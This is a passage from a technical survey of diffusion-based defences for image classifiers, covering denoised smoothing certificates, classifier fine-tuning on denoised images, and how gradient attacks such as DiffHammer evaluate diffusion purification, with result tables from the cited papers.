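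### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model turns pure noise into a picture, often over hundreds of steps, so it needs practice at every noise level in between. Each training step picks a timestep t at random and mixes a clean picture x with Gaussian noise η, in the same way as ADBM:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

The value of α falls from nearly 1 at early timesteps to nearly 0 at late ones. Given the noisy picture and the timestep, the network predicts the noise as η̂, which yields an estimate of the clean picture:

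$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\eta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Denoised smoothing needs only this estimate, so a defender can use the model as a Gaussian denoiser with an adjustable noise level and ignore its ability to generate pictures.

### Matching the noise to a timestep

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the picture at full strength, giving x + ση, whereas a diffusion model expects a picture dimmed by a factor of √α. Multiplying the noisy picture by √α fixes the brightness. The noise then also has the right strength if √α σ = √(1−α), which means

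$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For σ = 0.5, this gives α = 0.8, and the rescaled image is 0.894x + 0.447η, the same mixture that the model was trained on at that timestep.

These diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Smoothing noise of 0.25 on the usual scale therefore becomes 0.5 on the model's scale, so α = 0.8 corresponds to the results labelled σ = 0.25 below.

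The complete procedure is:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the picture.
2. Find the timestep whose α matches σ, and multiply the noisy picture by √α.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean picture.
4. Label the estimate with the frozen classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and count the votes.

Carlini and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to use a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. The certificate is the same as for any other denoiser, but a single diffusion model works for every noise level σ.

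### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The ImageNet pipeline combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT large, a 305-million-parameter classifier that labels 88.6% of clean pictures correctly. Carlini and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pictures with 10,000 votes each. The last row of the table below shows the highest figure at each radius among the noise-trained methods in their comparison.

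| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues' denoiser | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Diffusion model, one step | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best classifier trained on noise | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to radius 2, but a noise-trained ensemble in their own comparison is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. Those gaps of one or two points could be chance, though the ten-point gap at radius 3 is too large for that. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong, giving the classifier evidence for the wrong category.

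Each figure in the table is also the best result from several noise levels (σ). Jeong and Shin (2023) object in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that a row of such figures doesn't describe any single classifier, because a defender has to choose σ without knowing which value suits each picture. Someone who wants guarantees at radius 2 has to use σ = 1. The pipeline then certifies 50.0% of pictures at radius 0.5, not 71.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 60.0%, compared with 82.8% at σ = 0.25.

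### How much the classifier contributes

Salman and colleagues got their 33% with ResNet-50. BEiT is a newer and stronger classifier and was trained on many more photographs, so some of the improvement comes from the classifier rather than the denoiser.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by putting the same diffusion model in front of two classifiers, one with extra pretraining data and one without.

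| Pipeline on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion model, Wide-ResNet, no extra data | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion model, vision transformer, extra data | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

Without extra data, about 70% of the gain remains at radius 0.25 and a little over half at radius 1. The denoiser doesn't account for all of this remaining gain, because Salman and colleagues used a different classifier. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) put one diffusion step in front of a Wide-ResNet trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. This combination certified 67% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.25 and 48% at 0.75, compared with 50% and 20% for Salman and colleagues, so better denoising probably accounts for much of the improvement on ImageNet too.

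The choice of classifier matters more as the noise increases. Jeong and Shin used the same ImageNet diffusion model with a smaller, CLIP-based classifier, which scores 85.2% on clean pictures, only about three points below BEiT. At σ = 1, their pipeline was 30.6% accurate on unattacked pictures, about half the accuracy Carlini and colleagues got with BEiT. Classifiers evidently differ far more on imperfectly denoised pictures than their clean accuracy suggests.

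### Training on more noise levels than the task needs

A diffusion model used for a single step does the same job as Salman and colleagues' denoiser, so its advantage must come from its size, design or training. Carlini and colleagues isolated the effect of training noise by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise levels used in training. For four of these training schemes, the table gives a frozen vision transformer's accuracy on pictures that were noised and then denoised in one step. The first row uses three separate models, each tested at the noise level it was trained on.

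| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Every level from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

Training a denoiser on the full range of noise levels raises accuracy at σ = 0.5 by 12 points over training at that level alone, even though the model spends only part of its training there. Adding just two other levels brings eight of those points. Denoisers trained at a single level also do poorly at other levels. The one trained at σ = 0.25 scores 16.2% at σ = 0.5, not far above random guessing.

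The experiment doesn't show why the extra levels help. Perhaps the network learns about fine detail from faint noise and overall shape from strong noise, and both are useful at the levels in between. Levels far above 1.0 add little, and they slightly reduce accuracy at σ = 1.0.

### Why one step beats many random steps

A diffusion model generates a picture by repeatedly estimating the clean picture, mixing that estimate with the noisy picture, and adding slightly weaker fresh noise. This produces sharper pictures than a single estimate, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers label them correctly less often. With noise of σ = 1, a single estimate was blurry but mostly faithful to the original photograph, while the full process produced realistic photographs with invented details, sometimes of a different subject.

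A tiny example from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, helps to explain this. Suppose that only two pictures exist, each with a single pixel, and that the pixel values are 1 and −1. Both are equally common. Noise with σ = 1 turns the first picture into 0.3. Xiao and colleagues show that an ideal random process, given a noisy picture z, returns each possible original x with probability

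$$P(x \mid z) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where p(x) measures how common x is. For z = 0.3, this gives a probability of about 65% for the right picture and 35% for the wrong one. The random process therefore returns a perfectly clean picture that is wrong about a third of the time.

A single step returns 0.29, the average of the possible originals weighted by the same probabilities. No such picture exists, but a classifier that separates the two at zero labels it correctly every time. In real photographs, this averaging shows up as blur.

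The random process makes mistakes because it draws fresh noise, not because it takes many steps. Deterministic samplers also take many steps but add no noise. In the example, such a sampler moves every positive value to 1 and every negative value to −1, so its output is sharp and correct. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler that runs the diffusion model 35 times per picture.

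| Classifier and sampler | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, one step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, deterministic steps | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer, one step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer, deterministic steps | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

At the highest noise level, accuracy on the denoised images rises by 18 points for the Wide-ResNet but only three for the vision transformer, probably because the transformer already handles blur well. These figures are not certified accuracy.

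### Sharp pictures in a single pass

Li and colleagues replaced the deterministic sampler's many steps with a consistency model, a network trained to jump straight to the end of the sampler's path. Training a network to generate images doesn't ensure that it preserves the original subject, so they then fine-tuned it to reduce the perceptual difference between its output and the clean picture. This training does not use the frozen classifier.

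On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned consistency model reached 62.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 55.6% for Carlini and colleagues' one-step method. But the consistency model derives from a newer diffusion model, which scores 58.8% in one step and 60.4% with its full deterministic path. The gain over that model's one-step result is 3.6 points, or 18 pictures. The consistency model scored 59.8% before it was fine-tuned on perceptual distance, and fine-tuning on pixel distance instead brought no improvement at this radius. The ImageNet test used only 100 pictures, at the low resolution of 64 by 64.

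### Voting over random reconstructions

DensePure keeps the random process and reduces its errors with a second vote. For each noisy copy, Xiao and colleagues run ten random denoising steps, repeat this 40 times, and classify all 40 results. The most common label becomes that copy's one vote in the main count. In the two-picture example, one random reconstruction is right 65% of the time, but the majority of 40 is right about 96% of the time. The certificate still holds because it allows the function inside the main vote to be random.

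Xiao and colleagues compared this with their own run of the one-step method, using the same diffusion model, the same frozen BEiT classifier and 500 ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, run by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

DensePure's certified accuracy is higher at every radius, by up to 11 points, but it runs the diffusion model 400 times as often. Taking more steps raised certified accuracy when the inner vote was used and lowered it otherwise, as expected from the two-picture example.

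DensePure also appears to beat the noise-trained classifiers at radius 3, with 25.8% against 23.4%. That lead is doubtful, because the one-step method scored 19.0% in the DensePure paper's test but only 13.1% in Carlini and colleagues' test. At radius 1.5, the one-step method's two scores differ by nearly nine points, more than different test pictures would normally cause. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable here than comparisons between papers.

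### Different noise for different pictures

Jeong and Shin's cascade picks the noise level σ separately for each image, starting with the highest. If one label wins more than half the votes at σ = 1, the cascade returns it. Otherwise it tries 0.5 and then 0.25.

An attacker might exploit this by making one of the skipped levels return a confident wrong answer, so the certificate has to cover those levels too. If the cascade stops at noise level σ with a share p of the votes for the winner, and q is the largest share that any other label got at a skipped level σ′, the radius is

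$$R = \min\Big\{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),\ \min_{\sigma' > \sigma}\ \sigma'\,\Phi^{-1}(1-q)\Big\}$$

Suppose the cascade stops at σ = 0.25, where the predicted label has 95% of the votes. That level alone would give a radius of 0.41. If a rival label had 30% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and 40% at σ = 1, those levels would limit the radius to 0.26 and 0.25. The certified radius is the smallest of the three, 0.25.

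Jeong and Shin also fine-tuned the diffusion model, with the classifier fixed, to make the pipeline less confident when it is wrong. If two noisy copies of a training picture receive the same wrong label, the loss pushes the prediction for one of them towards a different label. Such a picture is then more likely to be passed to a lower noise level, where the pipeline is more accurate.

| ImageNet, CLIP-based classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
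|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | – | – |
| σ = 1 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Cascade | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 14.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned diffusion model | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 14.1% |

The cascade has higher certified accuracy than σ = 1 at every radius, and more than twice the accuracy on unattacked pictures. For someone who cares only about radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 is still the better choice, because its certified accuracy there is 17 points higher than even the fine-tuned cascade's.

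Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, spread the noise over many denoising steps instead. Their process starts from pure noise and uses the input to steer each step, while fresh noise limits how much an attacker's change can affect the result. The steps share a fixed budget:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} \le \frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

Using the input twice, with noise of √2 σ each time, therefore takes up as much of the budget as using it once with noise of σ, and gives the same certificate. Once the budget runs out, the model finishes the image without using the input again.

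The tests used a frozen BEiT classifier on 250 ImageNet images, with five inner votes for both multi-step methods. The figures are certified accuracy at radius 0, which counts correct answers without requiring a minimum robustness.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive method, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

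One denoising step is good enough at σ = 1 but falls behind by four to eight points with stronger noise. The results of the adaptive method and DensePure never differ by more than three images, so most of the benefit seems to come from taking several steps and voting, not from the adaptive use of the input.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also varies the noise level σ between images, but still builds its base classifiers from a diffusion denoiser followed by a classifier. Jeong and Shin warn that several earlier schemes for choosing σ for each input had invalid certificates.

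Other recent work gives up the frozen classifier. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) replaces the denoiser and classifier with one network that makes its prediction in a single step, and reports better results than classical randomized smoothing at a fraction of the cost of diffusion-based methods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* keeps the diffusion model but points out that its one-step output equals

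$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\eta - \hat\eta)$$

so any error in the predicted noise grows in proportion to σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the denoised versions moved steadily further from the originals as σ increased. The paper claims the best certified accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which it achieves by training the classifier to tolerate these errors.

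## Fitting the classifier to denoised images

A frozen classifier was trained on clean photographs, but in denoised smoothing it receives only denoised images. On CIFAR-10, the Wide-ResNet that Carlini and colleagues used labels 95.2% of clean images correctly, but only 35.8% of images denoised in one step after noise of σ = 1 is added. For their vision transformer, the figures are 97.9% and 50.8%. Training the classifier on denoised images recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the classifier is then no longer frozen.

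### What the lost accuracy costs

Denoised copies go wrong in two ways. Some are blurred but still show the right subject, so a classifier could learn to label them correctly. Others contain invented detail, and if the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, no classifier can tell from that copy that the original showed a dog.

Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that 2% of a photograph's denoised copies have lost their subject. Another 8% are only blurred, but the frozen classifier gets them wrong too. The correct label then has p_A = 0.90, and the certified radius is

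$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$$

If the classifier learned to classify the blurred copies correctly, p_A would rise to 0.98 and the radius to 0.25 × 2.05, or 0.51. The photograph would then count towards certified accuracy at radius 0.5, even with the same denoiser. The same eight-point gain adds much less to the radius when the majority is weak. Going from 60% to 68% of the votes raises it only from 0.06 to 0.12.

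### Training on denoised pictures

Carlini and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, denoised them, and continued training the classifier on the results with the true labels. They did not change the diffusion model. The table gives certified accuracy before and after this extra training.

| Classifier | Tuned on denoised pictures | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
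| Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet | Yes | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Vision transformer | No | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

At radius 0.5, tuning adds 8.1 points for the Wide-ResNet and 2.5 for the transformer. The transformer gains less because it already classifies denoised images more accurately. It also had extra pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design. After a short period of tuning, the Wide-ResNet, which was trained only on CIFAR-10, matches or beats the untuned transformer at every radius and is slightly ahead of the tuned transformer at the two larger radii.

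Carlini and colleagues say that tuning takes negligible compute compared with training the diffusion model and classifier. They concede that the tuned version is no longer strictly "off-the-shelf".

### Copies that have lost their subject

Some denoised copies no longer show the right subject. If the classifier is tuned on a copy that is labelled "dog" but now shows a cat, the training loss pushes it to call that cat a dog. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, argue that this harms the classifier, and they leave such copies out.

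Their method makes several denoised copies of each training picture and keeps those that the classifier labels correctly. It repeats the selection at every training step, so a blurred copy rejected early on can be kept later, once the classifier has learned to label it correctly. If the classifier mislabels every copy, the method keeps the one with the highest score for the right label.

A second loss applies only to pictures whose copies all pass. It trains the classifier to hold its prediction steady under a small change to the denoised copies, chosen to disturb its output as much as possible. Jang and colleagues tested the parts separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at σ = 1, using a vision transformer.

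| Copies used for the label loss | Pictures attacked in training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| All | Those whose copies all pass | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| Correctly labelled only | Those whose copies all pass | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Correctly labelled only | All | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

These results only partly support the argument. Leaving the failed copies out of the label loss gains one or two points at the larger radii but loses four at radius 0, where bad training examples should do the most visible damage. One possible reason is that the method uses the classifier's mistakes to decide which copies have lost their subject, so it also discards difficult copies that are still faithful. The attack accounts for more of the gain at large radii. Selection is necessary for the attack,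 because attacking every picture reduces the classifier to random guessing.

On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used a low-rank adapter to tune about 1% of the 87 million weights in a CLIP-based transformer. It certified 71.9% of images at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2. Carlini and colleagues' frozen BEiT, which is three and a half times as large, certified 71.1% and 29.5% with the same diffusion model. So tuning made little difference at radius 0.5 but a large difference at radius 2, where the noise is strong.

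Jeong and Shin's cascade uses a frozen classifier of the same design and size as the one that Jang and colleagues tuned. Jang and colleagues list certified accuracy at radius 2 as 14.6% for the cascade and 39.4% for their own pipeline, although the two are about equally accurate on unattacked images (69.0% and 66.2%). The pipelines also choose the noise level differently, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the benefit comes from fitting the classifier.

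Jeong and Shin had tuned the diffusion model instead, because they thought tuning the whole classifier could take a prohibitive amount of computation. That choice looks doubtful for a diffusion model with 552 million weights, because tuning it to improve the final label means propagating gradients through both networks. When the classifier is tuned on randomly noised pictures, the denoiser's output serves only as training data, so gradients pass only through the classifier.

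### Searching for the worst noise

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia and colleagues, also trains the classifier, but on noise chosen to cause trouble. Covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use differ from those it trained on. The paper traces the shift to the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, since any error in that estimate stays in the denoised picture. Retraining the diffusion model with a loss that takes account of the classifier might reduce the error, but Hedayatnia and colleagues consider that too expensive. They leave the diffusion model alone and teach the classifier to tolerate its errors:

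$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\eta}\ -\log F_\phi\big(\hat{x}(\eta)\big)_y\Big]$$

Here φ is the classifier's weights, x̂(η) is the image after adding noise η and denoising once, and F_φ(·)_y is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The inner problem is to find the noise that makes the classifier most wrong.

Searching all possible noise is infeasible, so training starts from random Gaussian noise. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise, through the classifier and the diffusion model, and moves each noise value a small step in the direction that increases the loss. The classifier then trains on the resulting denoised image. The default was one step, because more steps make training much slower.

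This is closer to ordinary adversarial training than the paper's description suggests. Adding a change u to the noise gives the denoiser exactly the same input as adding σu to the picture:

$$x + \sigma(\eta + u) = (x + \sigma u) + \sigma\eta$$

The search therefore computes the attack on the image through the whole pipeline, much as ADBM's training does, but here the classifier is trained and the denoiser stays fixed. Some of the benefit may come from the classifier becoming more resistant to attacks in general, rather than more tolerant of the diffusion model's errors.

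The next table compares certified accuracy for the frozen classifier, for tuning on random noise as Carlini and colleagues did, and for tuning on the searched noise. All the figures come from Hedayatnia and colleagues' paper, and the last column gives their best setting for each radius.

| Dataset and classifier | Radius | Frozen | Random noise | Searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.25 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
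| MNIST, LeNet | 1.25 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, BEiT v2 base | 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, BEiT v2 base | 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| ImageNet, BEiT v2 base | 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from tuning on random noise, and the search adds about four to six points. MNIST leaves little room for improvement. At radius 0.25, the best classifiers trained without a denoiser already reach 99.0%, so adding one hurts more than it helps.

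The ImageNet test used only 100 pictures. The search beat random noise by six pictures at radius 0.5 and by one at radius 2, which is weak evidence for a claim to the best results yet. The CIFAR-10 figures, from 500 pictures, are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. At radius 1, the ResNet-110 tuned on random noise scores 42.8%, while Carlini and colleagues got only 35.5% from a tuned vision transformer, a much stronger classifier. The two evaluations probably differ in some way, so the gains within the paper are more trustworthy than its lead over other papers.

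### Adding noise a second time

A classifier can also be fitted to noise instead of to denoised pictures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, add a second round of noise after the denoiser has removed the first:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the picture, and denoise it in one step.
2. Make several copies of the denoised picture, and add fresh noise to each, usually weaker than the first.
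3. Classify these copies and average the probabilities. The top label counts as one vote.
4. Repeat from the start for the main vote, and compute the radius from σ as before.

The certificate still holds because the second noise is part of the function inside the main vote.

Putting noise back makes sense only if the classifier can handle noisy photographs. It must have been trained on photographs with Gaussian noise, or with SmoothAdv, a method that also attacks the noisy photographs during training. With an ordinary pretrained classifier, the restored noise would bring back the problem the denoiser is meant to solve. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BEiT on noisy photographs for 30 passes over ImageNet. They didn't train it on denoised ones, because running the diffusion model on so many photographs would have taken a lot of computation.

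| ImageNet, BEiT large | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Trained on noise, no denoiser | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Trained on noise, with denoiser | 60.2% | 43.8% | 31.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Trained on noise, denoiser and second noise | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |

Putting a denoiser in front of the noise-trained BEiT lowers its certified accuracy by ten points at radius 0.5. This is the same kind of mismatch as before, because the classifier was trained on noisy images and is now given blurred ones. Adding a second round of noise after denoising makes the images resemble the training data again, and certified accuracy rises above all the other rows. Zhang and colleagues add slightly more noise than the classifier was trained with, to make up for the blur.

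In the first two rows, training the large classifier on noise, with no denoiser, does about as well as freezing the same classifier behind a diffusion model. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the frozen BEiT worked at a higher resolution and the first row comes from Carlini and colleagues' own test.

DiffSmooth adds little computation. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 10,000 votes and ResNet-50, a much smaller classifier than BEiT, took 564 seconds with a single second-round copy per vote, and the diffusion model accounted for 553 of those seconds. Using 21 copies raised the total to 776 seconds. A defender can also reduce computation by taking fewer main votes. With 2,000 votes of five copies each, BEiT ran the diffusion model a fifth as often and certified 75.6% of pictures at radius 0.5, which was still more than the frozen pipeline.

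### What the defender gives up

All these methods change the classifier's weights, so a customer who can reach the model only through an API cannot use them. The provider can, but must then maintain a second model, which the provider in Salman and colleagues' example wanted to avoid. With a low-rank adapter, the second model takes little extra storage, but the provider still has to validate it separately and retune it whenever the original changes.

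Jang and colleagues tuned a separate classifier for each noise level, so a provider using their method to offer three levels of protection would maintain three tuned classifiers as well as the original. With a frozen classifier, one diffusion model covers all three levels.

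## Diffusion purification without a guarantee

Certifying one picture takes thousands of votes, each requiring a separate pass through the diffusion model. A defender who doesn't need a proof can clean each picture once and classify the result. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method, called DiffPure, and reported higher robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained classifiers. Other groups later found stronger attacks that reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to between 42% and 47%.

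### One noisy copy and one answer

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the input image, then runs a pretrained diffusion model's random reverse process from that noise level back to zero, typically in about 100 small steps. An ordinary frozen classifier then labels the result.

The noise is meant to swamp the attack. Write p_t for the distribution of clean pictures after noising up to time t, and q_t for the distribution of attacked ones. Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, never grows as noise is added:

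$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

Too much noise destroys the subject of the picture as well as the adversarial perturbation, so the defender has to choose an intermediate amount. In tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

The theorem proves that the gap shrinks, but not that it is small at the noise level the defender picks. With the usual noise schedule, the CIFAR-10 setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 levels to each pixel value, about five times the size of an 8/255 attack. But an attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 along the attack's direction. The attack therefore shifts the mean of the noisy picture's distribution by about ten standard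 deviations.

For the same reason, a vote couldn't certify DiffPure's claimed robustness at this budget. With noise this weak, 10,000 unanimous votes would certify an ℓ2 radius of about 0.54, less than a third of the ℓ2 distance that an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can move an image. DiffPure's resistance to such attacks can therefore be measured only by running them.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 pictures, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra data. It also did well against attacks that such classifiers hadn't trained on, including one that slightly warps the picture, where DiffPure kept 55.0% and a classifier trained on per-pixel attacks kept 4.8%.

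### Gradients through a hundred steps

An exact attack has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Standard software stores the intermediate values of each step, so 100 steps need roughly 100 times the memory of one. Designers of earlier purifiers avoided this problem by using query attacks or BPDA, which usually treats the purifier's derivative as the identity. The identity is a poor approximation for a diffusion purifier, which changes even a clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

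Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the finished picture, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how closely the numerical solver retraces the path. If the solver drifts, the attack follows a wrong gradient and fails more often, which makes the defence appear more robust than it is.

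Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, shortened the chain of denoising steps so that an attacker can backpropagate through it directly. The shorter chain removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker uses the resulting gradient against the full purifier. The table shows how this changed the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is a purifier that steers the reverse process towards the incoming picture, and ADP uses a closely related type of generative model.

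| Purifier | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |

The first row is the cleanest comparison, because both figures come from projected gradient descent with averaging over random draws. Changing only how the attacker computed the gradient lowered robust accuracy by 28 points. With the better gradients, AutoAttack still left DiffPure at 63.6%, 17 points higher than under projected gradient descent, a gap much like the one Li and colleagues found later. Nie and colleagues had used AutoAttack with the weaker gradients. In their other experiments, Lee and Kim used 512 pictures, 200 attack steps and 20 random draws per step.

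A shortened chain gives only an approximate gradient, so even 46.8% could have been too high. Li and colleagues checked this with gradient checkpointing, which keeps a few intermediate images in memory and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This takes more computation but gives the full gradient. DiffPure with 100 reverse steps scored 45.8%, so Lee and Kim's approximation had lost very little.

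In *DiffAttack* (2023), Kang, Song and Li attribute the failure of earlier attacks to memory demands, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode along the diffusion chain. Their attack adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps, so it doesn't rely entirely on gradients propagated back from the final label.

### When the random runs disagree

Averaging the gradient over random draws works if most runs of the purifier share a weakness. Suppose instead that 60% of runs end in the wrong label when the attacker brightens a patch, and the other 40% do so when the attacker darkens it. Say that each level of brightening raises the loss by 1 in the larger group and lowers it by 1.5 in the smaller group. The average gradient is then

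$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1.5 = 0$$

and the attack has no direction to follow, although brightening alone would defeat 60% of the runs.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this the gradient dilemma and design an attack to avoid it. At each step, the attack draws ten runs of the purifier and estimates which of them the same perturbation could defeat. It gives those runs more weight when it combines the gradients at the classifier's input, then sends the result back through one representative run instead of all ten. Using one run makes the attack about ten times faster but slightly weaker.

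The test used 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 and up to 150 attack steps, with ten purifier runs on each attacked picture. The middle column gives the average accuracy over the ten runs. The last column counts a picture only if the classifier labels it correctly in all ten.

| Attack on DiffPure | Average of ten runs | Correct in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| BPDA | 70.7% | 36.7% |
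| AutoAttack with *DiffAttack*'s extra loss | 57.6% | 33.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 52.7% | 31.1% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% |

DiffHammer lowers average accuracy by ten points more than projected gradient descent does, and most of its effect comes within about 20 steps. The attack needs the purifier's derivative. When Wang, Fu and colleagues replaced that derivative with the identity, as BPDA does, DiffPure's measured accuracy went back up by 27 points.

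The gain over ordinary averaging may be smaller than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues got DiffPure down to about the same level using plain projected gradient descent with exact gradients and more steps, though their setup was different. DiffHammer's advantage may be as much in reaching that level quickly as in going below it.

### Ten attempts instead of one

Most evaluations run the purifier once on each finished adversarial picture. An attacker with access to the service can submit the same picture again and hope for a different draw. If each run mislabels it with probability q, the chance of at least one error in m attempts is

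$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

If the picture fools the defence with probability q = 0.1 on each run, the defence would probably pass a single test run, but an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once.

The last column of the table measures this risk. Its first row is the baseline, since DiffPure mislabels about 23% of clean pictures in at least one of ten runs even without an attack. DiffHammer therefore lowers the ten-run score from 76.6% to 22.7%.

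The score that matters depends on the use. Someone trying to get past a face login needs to succeed only once, while someone who wants a photo service to mislabel a picture consistently has to succeed on most runs. The defender can also take a majority vote over several runs, though every extra run adds another full pass through the purifier. With a vote, a picture that fails 10% of the time would almost always get the right label, but one that fails 60% of the time would usually get a wrong one.

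Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also trace the purifiers' apparent strength to inaccurate gradients and tests with a single random run. They go further and dispute the assumption on which purification rests, that the diffusion model moves an attacked picture back towards real data. They argue that the gradient attack acts on the diffusion model itself, which then produces pictures from a distribution that suits the attacker. They report that the defence collapses once the test allows for randomness and repeated submissions.

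### Purification or randomness

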